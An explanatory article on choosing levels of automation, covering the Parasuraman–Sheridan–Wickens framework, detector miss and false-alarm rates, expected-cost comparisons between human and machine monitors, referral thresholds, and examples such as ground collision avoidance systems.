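# Automation reliability and the costs of errors in choosing levels of automation

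## The 2000 framework and its two secondary criteria

Automation is the use of a device or system to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. For example, an autopilot holds a course, a bedside monitor tracks a heart rate, and a program flags suspicious card payments. A designer can usually choose how much to automate. The machine can gather information and leave the judgment to someone else, recommend an action, or act and report afterwards. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call these possibilities levels of automation. Choosing among them is hard because both machines and people make mistakes, and because people work differently when they supervise a machine than when they do the job alone. The choice therefore depends partly on the automation's reliability, meaning how often it is right, and on the consequences of its errors.

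In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published in an IEEE engineering journal, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an influential method for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for these decisions. They reasoned that automation changes the work left to people and can add coordination work, so designers should not automate a function just because a machine can perform it.

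### Stages, levels and the design loop

The framework divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. If an aircraft is descending towards a hillside, for example, a person or a machine has to acquire its height, speed and position, work out that its path meets the ground in twelve seconds, decide to pull up, and move the controls. A designer can automate each stage separately. Information automation covers acquisition and analysis, decision automation recommends or selects a course of action, and action automation carries it out.

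Within each stage automation can run from low to high. For decisions the authors use a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to judge that necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
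| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

The operator (the person who uses, supervises or takes over from the automation) makes the choice up to level 4. At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

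The scale fits decisions better than it fits information. Much of the framework comes from *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report that Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit. The report's panel rated information automation by six features. A highly automated display filters data, sends each user what that user needs, transforms raw readings into something more useful (such as a time to impact), attaches a degree of confidence, cross-checks its sensors and answers requests in ordinary language. The panel also warned that its levels are qualitative and relative, so the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. The report's conclusions used three dimensions, with acquisition and integration of information treated as one. The 2000 article separates acquisition from analysis, which gives the four stages.

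Two aviation systems illustrate the difference between levels. Both are designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The ground proximity warning system on airliners is at level 4. It detects the danger and warns the crew to pull up, and the crew decides whether to do so. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on fighters is at level 7. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes it as a monitor, which computes where the aircraft will be and whether a collision is highly likely, and a controller, which then flies the escape manoeuvre. The information stages of the two systems do much the same job, but the systems differ in who decides to act and who moves the controls.

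To use the framework, a designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and first evaluates its effects on people. *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010), Parasuraman's companion article to the framework, lists four such effects: mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), complacency (the habit of no longer checking a machine that usually works), and the decay of skills that the operator no longer practises. If the level does badly, the designer changes it and tests again. The designer applies the secondary criteria only after this evaluation. The 2000 article names reliability and the costs of decisions and actions "among others", and the companion article adds the ease of fitting the automation into the rest of the system. If the level does badly on these criteria, the designer again reconsiders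 the choice of level.

The first test needs a prediction of how people will behave at a given level, and researchers disagree about how good such predictions are. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the existing models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. Designers could still use the loop, but it would take more work, because they would have to observe the human effects instead of looking them up in a table. The 1998 panel had already called for simulations with people at the controls, followed by gradual introduction and close monitoring.

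### Counting a detector's errors

Most of the systems for which this choice matters contain a detector, an automated component that decides whether a hazard or some other target condition is present. A *hit* is an alert when the hazard is present. The two possible errors are a *miss*, which is a failure to alert when the hazard is present, and a *false alarm*, which is an alert when it is absent. Correctly giving no alert when the hazard is absent usually accounts for the great majority of outcomes.

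The 1998 panel reported a calculation by Parasuraman and others for a detector that looks excellent on paper. It catches 99.9% of real hazards and raises an alert in only 5.9% of harmless cases. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the hazard is present, is 1 in 1,000. Applied to a million cases, those rates give the following counts:

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
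| Alert | 999 | 58,941 | 59,940 |
| No alert | 1 | 940,059 | 940,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the column of real hazards, the hit rate is 999 out of 1,000 and the miss rate is 1 out of 1,000. In the column of harmless cases, the false alarm rate is 58,941 out of 999,000. An operator sees only the alerts, which are the top row, so what matters to her is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true. Here it is 999 out of 59,940, or about 1 in 60. (The panel printed 1 in 59, presumably because it rounded the false alarm rate.) An operator who learned from experience would correctly come to treat each alert as almost certainly false.

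Few of the alerts are true because the hazard is rare. The same detector would have a positive predictive value of about 65% if the hazard were present in one case out of ten, and about 15% at one in a hundred. To make half of the alerts true at the original base rate, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5.9% to roughly 0.1% without losing any hits, which would be hard to achieve with a detector that already looked nearly perfect.

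The counts also show that "reliability" can mislead in its plainest sense, the share of outputs that are correct. That share is 94.1% here (941,058 out of a million), but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.9%. When hazards are rare, the score mostly measures how a detector handles harmless cases, and two detectors with the same score can make entirely different errors.

Which errors a detector makes depends on its *threshold*, the strength of evidence at which it raises an alert or acts. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the detector itself improves. The 1998 panel observed that designers of warning systems tend to set thresholds to avoid misses, because a missed collision does so much harm. It also reported that when the ground proximity warning was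 new, bugs produced an unacceptable number of false alarms, and pilots came to trust the system less than it deserved, with the danger that they would ignore a real warning.

For Auto GCAS, engineers reversed the usual priority between misses and false alarms. They judge such systems on two qualities, which *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) calls protection and nuisance. Poor protection means misses, and a nuisance is a false alarm in which the system takes control of the aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft, probably because an unwanted pull-up is itself dangerous during low flying or combat, and because pilots who experience a few of them will turn the system off and lose its protection.

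This priority leads to a strict definition of nuisance. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts an activation as nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its permitted maximum before the moment of closest approach. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early. The paper adds that a complete system must also satisfy a wider principle of doing no harm.

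The level of automation affects how accurate the detector can be. A crew needs several seconds to hear a warning, believe it and pull on the controls, so the warning has to come while there is still a fair chance that the pilot has seen the hill and is about to turn. An automatic pull-up needs almost none of that time, so the monitor can wait until nearly every harmless explanation has been ruled out, and it can have fewer false alarms for the same number of misses. Moving from level 4 to level 7 therefore makes false alarms less frequent but each one more serious. Detector error rates measured at one level can't be assumed to hold at the other.

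### What a reliability figure leaves out

Parasuraman and colleagues accept that engineers can estimate reliability, but warn that estimates such as .997 look more exact than they are. Such figures usually come from a *fault tree*. The analyst starts with a failure, lists its possible causes and the causes of those causes, and assigns each a probability. In the 1998 panel's illustration, a radar function fails if the antenna, the computers, the displays, or the controller's attention fails. If each of the four works 99.9% of the time, the whole function works 99.6% of the time. A backup computer helps greatly, because both computers must then fail together for the function to be lost. Two computers that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million, provided that their failures are independent.

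The most basic problem with .997 is that it estimates an average without giving the spread around it. Suppose engineers run a system a thousand times and count three failures. The estimate is .997, but on ordinary statistical assumptions the data are compatible with a reliability from about .991 to .999. A system at the bottom of that range would fail roughly fourteen times as often as one at the top. That spread can matter more than the average to a designer deciding whether a person should stand by.

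Rare failures make the problem worse. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than three times in a thousand, engineers need about a thousand runs without a failure, and for one failure in a million they need about three million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Auto GCAS is an example. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the FAA that does not represent its policy, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a route to certifying the system for small private aircraft. Their test aircraft flew 53 sorties, totaling 61.3 hours, with few nuisances. The fatal accident rate that the FAA wants to reduce was 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours, and 61 hours is far too little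 flying to show whether a system raises or lowers a rate that low. LeClair and colleagues call their campaign limited and base much of the safety case on design instead. For example, they keep the collision avoidance components functionally independent of the autopilot.

Software is particularly hard to test. If a beam holds at two nearby loads, an engineer can assume it will hold at the loads in between. The same assumption isn't safe for software, because one unusual sequence of inputs can trigger a fault that thousands of similar sequences did not. Human components are no easier to test. The 1998 panel pointed out that error rates shift with fatigue, stress and experience, and that people violate the assumption that components fail independently. For example, a junior controller may hesitate to question a senior one. An operator may watch an unreliable machine more closely, or get so frustrated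 with it that her own work suffers.

Some failures cannot be assigned a probability in advance. A construction worker once cut the power supply of the New York approach control centre with a backhoe loader, and the panel doubted that any analyst would have included this in a fault tree. Parasuraman and colleagues make the related point that automation can fail even when every part works as designed, because the designers assumed conditions that do not hold. An Airbus A330 crashed this way at Toulouse in June 1994. When its automation began to level off at a chosen altitude, the software calculated a fixed table of vertical speeds from the conditions at that moment. It did not update the table when conditions changed during a simulated engine failure, so the automation continued as if both engines were giving full power. The nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft lost speed and went out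 of control. Repeated tests under the assumed conditions would have shown high reliability without revealing the risk of this crash.

The analysis is still useful, but the panel thought it was better used to find out which parts matter. Researchers in the nuclear industry repeated one analysis with different multipliers on the human error rate. They found where human error made a large difference and where it made hardly any, without needing to know the true error rate. This may help someone choosing a level of automation more than a figure like .997 would, because it identifies the points where a person's errors would strongly affect the outcome.

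Reliability matters more at some stages of automation than at others. Parasuraman and colleagues accept a higher level of information automation, even when it is imperfect, if the operator can still see the raw data. A display that highlights two aircraft and dims the others guides her attention but still lets her notice a third. She can't notice it if the display removes the other aircraft, or if the automation only recommends a left turn. Seeing the raw data also lets her learn when the aid tends to be wrong and adjust her trust accordingly.

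Access to raw data alone is a weak safeguard, though. The 1998 panel described a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after a sensor problem silently disabled its satellite navigation. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not check other available sources of position that would have shown the error. The framework should probably also require that operators have some reason to look at the raw data, because they lose that reason when automation has worked for years. Experiments on how people respond to imperfect aids at different stages are directly relevant to this problem.

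### The rule on costs

Reliability alone is not enough to judge decision automation, because some wrong decisions do almost no harm and others kill people. Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If an automated choice goes wrong once in a hundred times and each error takes 50 dollars to fix, the risk is 50 cents per decision. If a choice goes wrong once in a million times and each error destroys an aircraft worth 50 million dollars, the risk is 50 dollars per decision, a hundred times as much. (Expected cost is the sum of these products over every kind of error.) Any inaccuracy in the reliability figure carries over to the risk. If the one-in-a-million estimate is off by a factor of ten, so is the risk, and estimates of very rare failures are the most likely to be off by that much.

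The 2000 framework favours a high level of automation where the risk is low, because little harm is done if the automation fails when the operator has lost track of what it is doing. A high level also leaves the operator more attention for serious decisions, since there is no need to approve every trivial one. The 1998 panel's example of a low-risk task was the handover of an aircraft from one controller to the next, which has predictable consequences. The panel contrasted this with an instruction sent to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may misunderstand.

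The panel had concluded that tasks with more uncertainty and risk should stay at lower levels of decision automation. The 2000 framework keeps this as the general tendency and adds two exceptions.

Emergencies that leave a person too little time to act are an exception to the rule of keeping a human in charge when the risk is high. When instruments detect certain faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core automatically, because an operator could not reliably respond before the accident. High stakes favor more automation in such cases, where the machine's error rate should be compared with that of a person who has only seconds to think.

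Auto GCAS falls under this exception, although the pilot may be unable to respond at all, rather than merely short of time. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee from an allied air force who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the aircraft away from the ground. The trainee could not have responded to a level 4 warning. This partly explains why the two levels coexist. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* notes that warnings have virtually eliminated crashes into the ground for large airlines, while fighters, helicopters and light aircraft still suffer them. Unlike airline crews, who fly with two pilots and rarely manoeuvre hard, a fighter pilot is alone, busy and sometimes unconscious.

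The service record supports the higher level for fighters. LeClair and colleagues state that the system significantly reduced these crashes, which manual systems had not reduced as much as wanted. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them, and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither source dates its count, and one more rescue would explain the difference. Both organisations have a stake in the system and count only its successes, and a full judgment also needs the number of unwanted pull-ups. Still, the users have kept level 7. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving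 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports ongoing work to expand and upgrade it on the F-16.

The other exception concerns high-risk decisions that a person would have time to make. If no one will ever have to take over from the system, the authors accept a high level of automation even for these decisions, because it does not matter whether an operator is complacent or out of practice. If someone must take over when things go wrong, they think a high level of decision automation is probably unsuitable, and the designer has to show that operators will keep their awareness, vigilance and skill.

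The 1998 panel's model of failure recovery explains why it matters so much that an operator may have to take over. Safety after a failure depends on the margin between the time available and the time the operator needs. Automation can shrink this margin in two ways. An operator with faded skills and a poor picture of the situation needs more time. Less time is available if managers have used the automation to run the system closer to its limits, for instance by packing aircraft more tightly. The danger grows with each gain in efficiency, but it isn't visible while everything works.

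Much therefore depends on the claim that no one will ever need to step in, and designers should probably make it less often than they would like. Organisations end up calling in a person to deal with events such as backhoe accidents and false design assumptions, whatever the plans said. The claim is most believable when the system can reach a safe state unaided. An aircraft in flight has no such state. A reactor that has shut down its chain reaction comes fairly close, although operators still have to make sure it stays cool.

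For high-risk decisions with a person in the loop, the authors also suggest keeping action automation low if decision automation is fairly high, so that the computer recommends an action and the operator carries it out. The pause to speak an instruction or turn a dial gives the operator a last chance to notice that the recommendation makes no sense, even though the physical step looks redundant. How many errors the step catches surely depends on how much it demands of the operator. Speaking an instruction in full makes the operator go through its content, whereas pressing a single key to approve it can become a reflex, especially when the last few hundred recommendations were right.

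### How secondary the secondary criteria are

Although the word "secondary" suggests that reliability and cost are for fine adjustment later, the primary evaluation already depends on reliability, because a designer cannot predict the workload at a given level of automation without first assuming how reliable it is. Parasuraman and colleagues say that the benefits of automation for workload and awareness are unlikely to hold if the automation is unreliable. The detector in the table above would aid attention if most of its alerts were true, but with 59 false alerts for every true one, it adds work.

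As automation failures become rarer, operators become less ready for them. The 1998 panel cited experiments by Parasuraman and others in which people were worse at detecting failures of consistently reliable automation than at detecting the same problems when they did the task by hand, especially when they had several tasks at once. Higher reliability reduces the number of errors that reach the operator but may increase the share she misses, so the net effect depends on the size of each change. The consequences of the remaining failures also matter, since they may be minor or disastrous.

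Reliability and cost can also overrule the primary criteria. Judged only by its effects on people, a level 7 system for avoiding the ground looks doubtful, because pilots might come to rely on it and watch their height less carefully. The cost of a crash justifies the system, as does the fact that an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all. The procedure allows for this because a designer can return to the provisional level and raise or lower it. Designers apply the primary criteria first, but this order does not rank the criteria by importance. It is a reasonable order because it keeps designers from automating a function merely because a reliable machine exists.

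The framework has no weights for its criteria. It sets no limit on how much awareness a designer may give up for a given reduction in workload, and no threshold for how far risk must fall before moving from level 5 to level 6. The two secondary criteria also overlap. The probability of an error counts once as unreliability and again as a factor in risk, so a designer who scored the criteria separately and added the scores would count it twice. The lack of weights hardly matters for trivial decisions or for emergencies too fast for human reflexes, since both can be automated. But in the many cases between these extremes, where errors have serious consequences, time is adequate and the detector is good but imperfect, two careful teams could apply the same criteria to the same evidence and choose levels 4 and 6. To settle their disagreement, they would have to express misses, false alarms and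 the operator's own mistakes in a common unit.

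## Comparing human and machine by expected cost

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a simple test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch a system for failures. The test compares the average cost of each one's errors and selects the one with the lower cost. It requires the miss rate and false alarm rate of both candidates, the base rate of failures, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

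### The criterion

Let p be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Misses then make up a share p·m of all cases, and false alarms a share (1 − p)·f. Multiplying each share by its cost and adding gives

expected cost per case = p·m·C_M + (1 − p)·f·C_F

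Often the machine misses fewer hazards than the person but raises more false alarms. It then wins if it saves more on misses than it adds in false alarms:

p·(m_person − m_machine)·C_M > (1 − p)·(f_machine − f_person)·C_F

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one case in a hundred is a hazard and a miss costs 1,000. The person misses 20% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. The machine misses 5% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. The table gives the expected cost per case when the cost of a false alarm (C_F) is 1 and when it is 50.

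| | Cost of misses | False alarms at C_F = 1 | Total | False alarms at C_F = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Machine | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.48 | 2.98 |

The machine has a lower expected cost than the person when false alarms cost little, but a higher one when they cost a lot. Their expected costs are equal when a false alarm costs about 38, or equivalently when a miss costs about 26 times as much as a false alarm. Their error rates are the same in both halves of the table, so a designer who knew only those rates could not have told which would have the lower expected cost.

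A useful baseline for both candidates is having no detector. At C_F = 1, treating every case as a hazard would have an expected cost of 0.99 per case, half the person's expected cost. The person in this example is far too reluctant to raise an alarm when false alarms have such a low cost, which suggests that the comparison partly measures where each candidate's threshold is set.

### The cheapest threshold

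To find the best threshold, consider a single case in which the evidence puts the probability of a hazard at q. Staying silent costs q·C_M on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − q)·C_F. Alerting is cheaper when

q > C_F / (C_M + C_F)

If a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50, the detector should alert whenever the probability of a hazard is above 4.8%. If a false alarm costs only 1, it should alert above 0.1%. That threshold is below the base rate of 1%, which explains why treating every case as a hazard did so well.

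Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how well a detector can separate real signals from noise, usually states the same rule in terms of a *likelihood ratio*. This is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hazard were present than if it were absent. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hazard after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The detector should therefore alert when the ratio exceeds

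β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) give a fuller version in which correct decisions also have costs. C_F then becomes the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct silence, and C_M the extra cost of a miss over a hit. In the example with costly false alarms, β* is 99 × 0.05, or 4.95. A rarer hazard or a costlier false alarm raises β*, and a costlier miss lowers it.

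The theory also separates a detector's threshold from its ability to tell hazards from harmless cases. In the standard model, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless cases and another of the same width for hazards. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, written d′. Moving the threshold doesn't change it. Sensitivity equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted to positions on a standard bell curve. In the example, the person has a d′ of 3.17 and the machine has a d′ of 3.29.

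So the machine is the slightly better detector, and it has the higher expected cost at C_F = 50 only because its threshold is wrong for that value of C_F. The next table compares the human and the machine at their best thresholds, assuming the bell curves fit.

| | C_F = 1, as set | C_F = 1, best threshold | C_F = 50, as set | C_F = 50, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.01 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
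| Machine | 0.55 | 0.27 | 2.98 | 2.05 |

The machine now has a slightly lower expected cost than the human at both error costs. At the higher error cost, it achieves this by accepting more misses (12% instead of 5%) in exchange for far fewer false alarms (1.7% instead of 5%). A fair comparison should therefore set the thresholds first. In practice this tends to favour machines, because an engineer can change a setting in software. Meyer and Kuchar note that people in experiments usually shift their thresholds less than the costs and base rates warrant.

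### A person who works with the detector

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, collects several objections to asking whether the human or the machine is better. The data needed for such comparisons depend on context and mostly do not exist, and a person who outperforms the machine in the morning may not do so after a long shift. Sheridan himself, in a 2002 book that Inagaki quotes, wrote that designers should discard the idea of comparing the two and keep only the facts about what each does best, because people and machines complement each other.

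The example supports his point. If the person and the machine make errors independently, and the system alerts whenever either detects a hazard, they both miss only 1% of hazards, while the false alarm rate rises to about 6%. At C_F = 1 the pair's expected cost is 0.16 per case, well below what either could achieve alone even at the best threshold, but a comparison between one person and one machine leaves this arrangement out.

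In most real systems, though, the machine raises an alert and a person then decides what to do about it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that it is a mistake to set the machine's threshold by its own hits and false alarms alone, as designers usually do. They modelled an automated monitor that raises alerts and a human monitor who examines the data and confirms or rejects each one. Both work from noisy information that partly overlaps. The threshold that was best for the automated monitor alone did not give the best joint performance, which was very sensitive to how well the threshold fitted the person's way of monitoring.

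A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer who never errs checks every alert, at a cost of 5 per check. A false alarm now wastes 5 rather than 50, so the machine should alert whenever q·1,000 exceeds 5, which means at any probability above 0.5%. Without the reviewer, it should alert only above 4.8%.

The operator's workload can instead favor a higher threshold. People who receive too many false alerts begin to ignore alerts, so no one acts on the extra hazards that a low threshold detects. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods as finding that a person and detector together may outperform the person alone only when the detector's false alarm rate is fairly low, which is hard to achieve when hazards are rare. The best threshold therefore depends on how much attention the operator has to spare. Sorkin and Woods expected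 large gains from tuning the detector to the operator's workload.

The person's threshold should move too. Meyer and Kuchar calculate two for her, one for when the machine has alerted and one for when it is silent. In the running example, with the machine at its original setting, an alert is 19 times as likely when a hazard is present as when it is absent. At C_F = 50, a person working alone should act on evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4.95. After an alert, her threshold drops to 0.26, so she should act unless her own evidence points fairly clearly to a harmless case. After silence, it rises to 94. Her best thresholds and the machine's depend on each other, so a designer has to solve for them together.

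Even at the best thresholds, pairing often gains little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest joint sensitivity for a person who also receives a yes-or-no signal from an aid. If both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, and if it is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the weaker member hardly matters. For a quick estimate they offer

d′_pair ≈ √(d′_person² + d′_aid² − 0.3 · d′_person · d′_aid)

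The losses from misplaced trust can easily exceed such gains. A person who relies too heavily on a poor aid does worse than she would alone, and if she relies too little on an excellent aid, the pair does worse than the aid would alone. These calculations assume that the person and the aid have uncorrelated information, which overstates how well the pair performs.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) makes a similar point. Suppose that either the user or the aid is right 70% of the time and the other is right 60% of the time, independently. Both are right in 42% of cases, and exactly one is right in 46%. If the user picks the right answer in 70% of those disagreements, the pair is right 74% of the time. Always siding with the more accurate one would give the right answer in 61% of the disagreements. A user who would pick correctly less often than that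 should always follow the aid if it is the more accurate of the two, and ignore it otherwise.

### Dismiss, refer or act

So far the person has looked at every case or every alert. In referral, the machine handles the clear cases alone and passes on the doubtful ones. The classic result is by C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it and leave it for a person to read. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs some smaller amount t, the machine should name the most probable character when its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise reject.

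The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. Given a probability q of a hazard, dismissing the case costs q·C_M and acting on it costs (1 − q)·C_F. Sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs a fixed fee r. The cheapest choice is then to

- dismiss the case if q is below r / C_M,
- act on it if q is above 1 − r / C_F,
- refer it if q lies in between.

With a review fee of 5, a miss costing 1,000 and a false alarm costing 50, the machine should dismiss cases with a probability below 0.5%, act on those above 90% and refer the rest. The referral range is lopsided because a miss costs far more than a false alarm. It disappears if the fee rises above 47.6, because a guess would then have a lower expected cost than a review even in the most doubtful case.

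Under this rule, a designer can set different levels of automation for different cases within one system. On the ten-level scale, the machine operates at level 7 or above for cases it dismisses or acts on, and at level 4 or below for cases it refers to a person. Some schemes for reading medical scans vary the level in this way, sorting scans by risk.

The referral zone is narrower when the reviewer makes errors. Suppose the reviewer has the same error rates as the person in the example, 20% for misses and 1% for false alarms. Referral then costs 5 + 200q + 0.5(1 − q), so the machine should dismiss cases when the probability of a hazard is below 0.7% and act when it is above 18%. The machine should now act at once on a case at 50%, which it would have referred to a perfect reviewer, because the one-in-five chance that this reviewer misses a real hazard costs more than an unneeded action would.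 If the reviewer misses half of the hazards, the zone shrinks to between about 1% and 8%.

These figures assume that the reviewer errs equally often on every case. She probably errs more on the referred cases, which tend to be hard for anybody, and less if she knows the machine's estimate and adjusts her own threshold to it. Either way, a referral rule based only on the uncertainty of the machine's estimate is incomplete. If the estimates for two cases are equally uncertain, but the reviewer could settle the first by looking out of the window and would be baffled by the second, only the first is worth referring.

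Computer scientists working on *learning to defer* build this comparison into the machine. They train it on past cases for which they know both the truth and the human expert's decision, so that it learns to hand over the cases the expert is likely to judge better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) notes that in these methods the machine shares none of its own information when it hands over a decision, and that researchers treat the expert's way of deciding as fixed. That last assumption seems fragile in practice, because an expert who sees only hard cases all day may come to judge them differently from the mixed cases in the training data.

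The cost of referral can also change from one second to the next. Inagaki analysed an engine failure during takeoff, where the crew must stop if the aircraft is slower than a speed called V1 and continue if it is faster. Pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. They may hesitate, because the alert may be false and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki compared the expected losses given that an alert had sounded, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority to decide. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the situation. This fits the three-zone rule, because the aircraft uses up runway while the pilot thinks, and near V1 there may be too little left.

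Inagaki also proved that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display has to change. It should show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which requires opposite responses before and after V1. He and two colleagues then found in experiments that the better display alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between pilot and computer.

### When the AI alone beats the assisted person

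A machine that refers a case can also show the reviewer its own recommendation. This extra information could never hurt a person who used it perfectly, but Amin and colleagues study people who make a particular mistake with it. The mistake is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might form a suspicion from a blood test and become more confident when an AI agrees, counting the test twice because the AI based its opinion on the same test.

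In their model, someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. The world contains many small clues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let b, h and a be the precision of the background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. (Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a higher value means a more accurate source.) The person alone has a loss of 1 / (b + h), and the AI alone has a loss of 1 / (b + a). With T standing for b + h + a, a person who neglects the overlap has a loss of

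1 / T + 2λa / T²

The first term would be the whole loss if the two sets of clues were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The table below applies these formulas to one case that Amin and colleagues plot, where b and h are both 1 and the person already knows two thirds of the AI's clues (λ = 0.67).

| Precision of the AI | Loss, person alone | Loss, assisted person | Loss, AI alone | Best choice |
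|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | Person alone |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 | Assisted person |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because she gives too much weight to an echo of what she already knew. A somewhat better AI brings enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.1, it does better without her. The general thresholds depend on the overlap:

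- If λ is below one half, assistance always improves on the person alone.
- Above one half, it does so only when a exceeds (b + h)(2λ − 1).
- Above ½ + h / (2(b + h)), which is 0.75 here, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the designer should simply pick whichever of the two is more precise.

A designer could easily misread the last row of the table, where removing the person lowers the modeled loss only because of how she uses the AI. If she combined the evidence correctly, her loss would be about 0.427, slightly lower than the AI's alone. Training her, or designing a display that separates the AI's new evidence from what she has already seen, could be an alternative to full automation. Hiding the recommendation, as learning to defer does, could be another, but the AI's new evidence would also be lost.

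Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes optimal if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That seems too strong even on their own assumptions. In the model, the AI can use only some clues, such as records and test results, and misses others that a doctor notices at the bedside. Unless their clues overlap very heavily, in which case matching the doctor's precision is enough, the AI has to become considerably more precise than she is before it should replace her. If the clues only she has outweigh all those the AI could ever use, it should never replace her. The thresholds also come from squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so designers can't apply them directly to problems where a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. The overlap in real occupations is still unknown, and Amin and colleagues leave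 measuring it to future work.

### From choosing a detector to choosing a level

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use expected cost to choose the level of automation. Their expected loss per decision is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at the chosen level, times the average severity of the harm. To this they add the running costs of automation and human oversight. The best level is the one at which a little more automation would save as much in running costs as it would add in expected loss. This level falls as failures become more likely or more severe, which matches the general tendency of the 2000 framework.

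The model is simple because it rests on two assumptions that do not always hold. The first is that the failure probability is the same at every level of automation. Auto GCAS is a counterexample, because an automatic pull-up can wait longer than a warning and so causes fewer false alarms. The second is that harm occurs only when the system carries out a wrong output. This implies that more automation can never prevent harm, which leaves out cases such as an unconscious pilot or a reactor that must shut down faster than anyone can react.

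Srivastava and Sah's main illustration also shows how hard it is to estimate the probabilities. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed software with a configuration error and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. They set this loss equal to the failure probability times 0.9 times an estimated maximum exposure of 500 million, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But 440 million is the actual loss from one deployment, whereas an expected loss is a probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. If such a fault struck one deployment in a thousand, the expected loss would have been 450,000 dollars per deployment, but Knight Capital would still have lost 440 million when it struck, so the loss is very weak evidence of how likely the failure was.

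### Where the numbers run out

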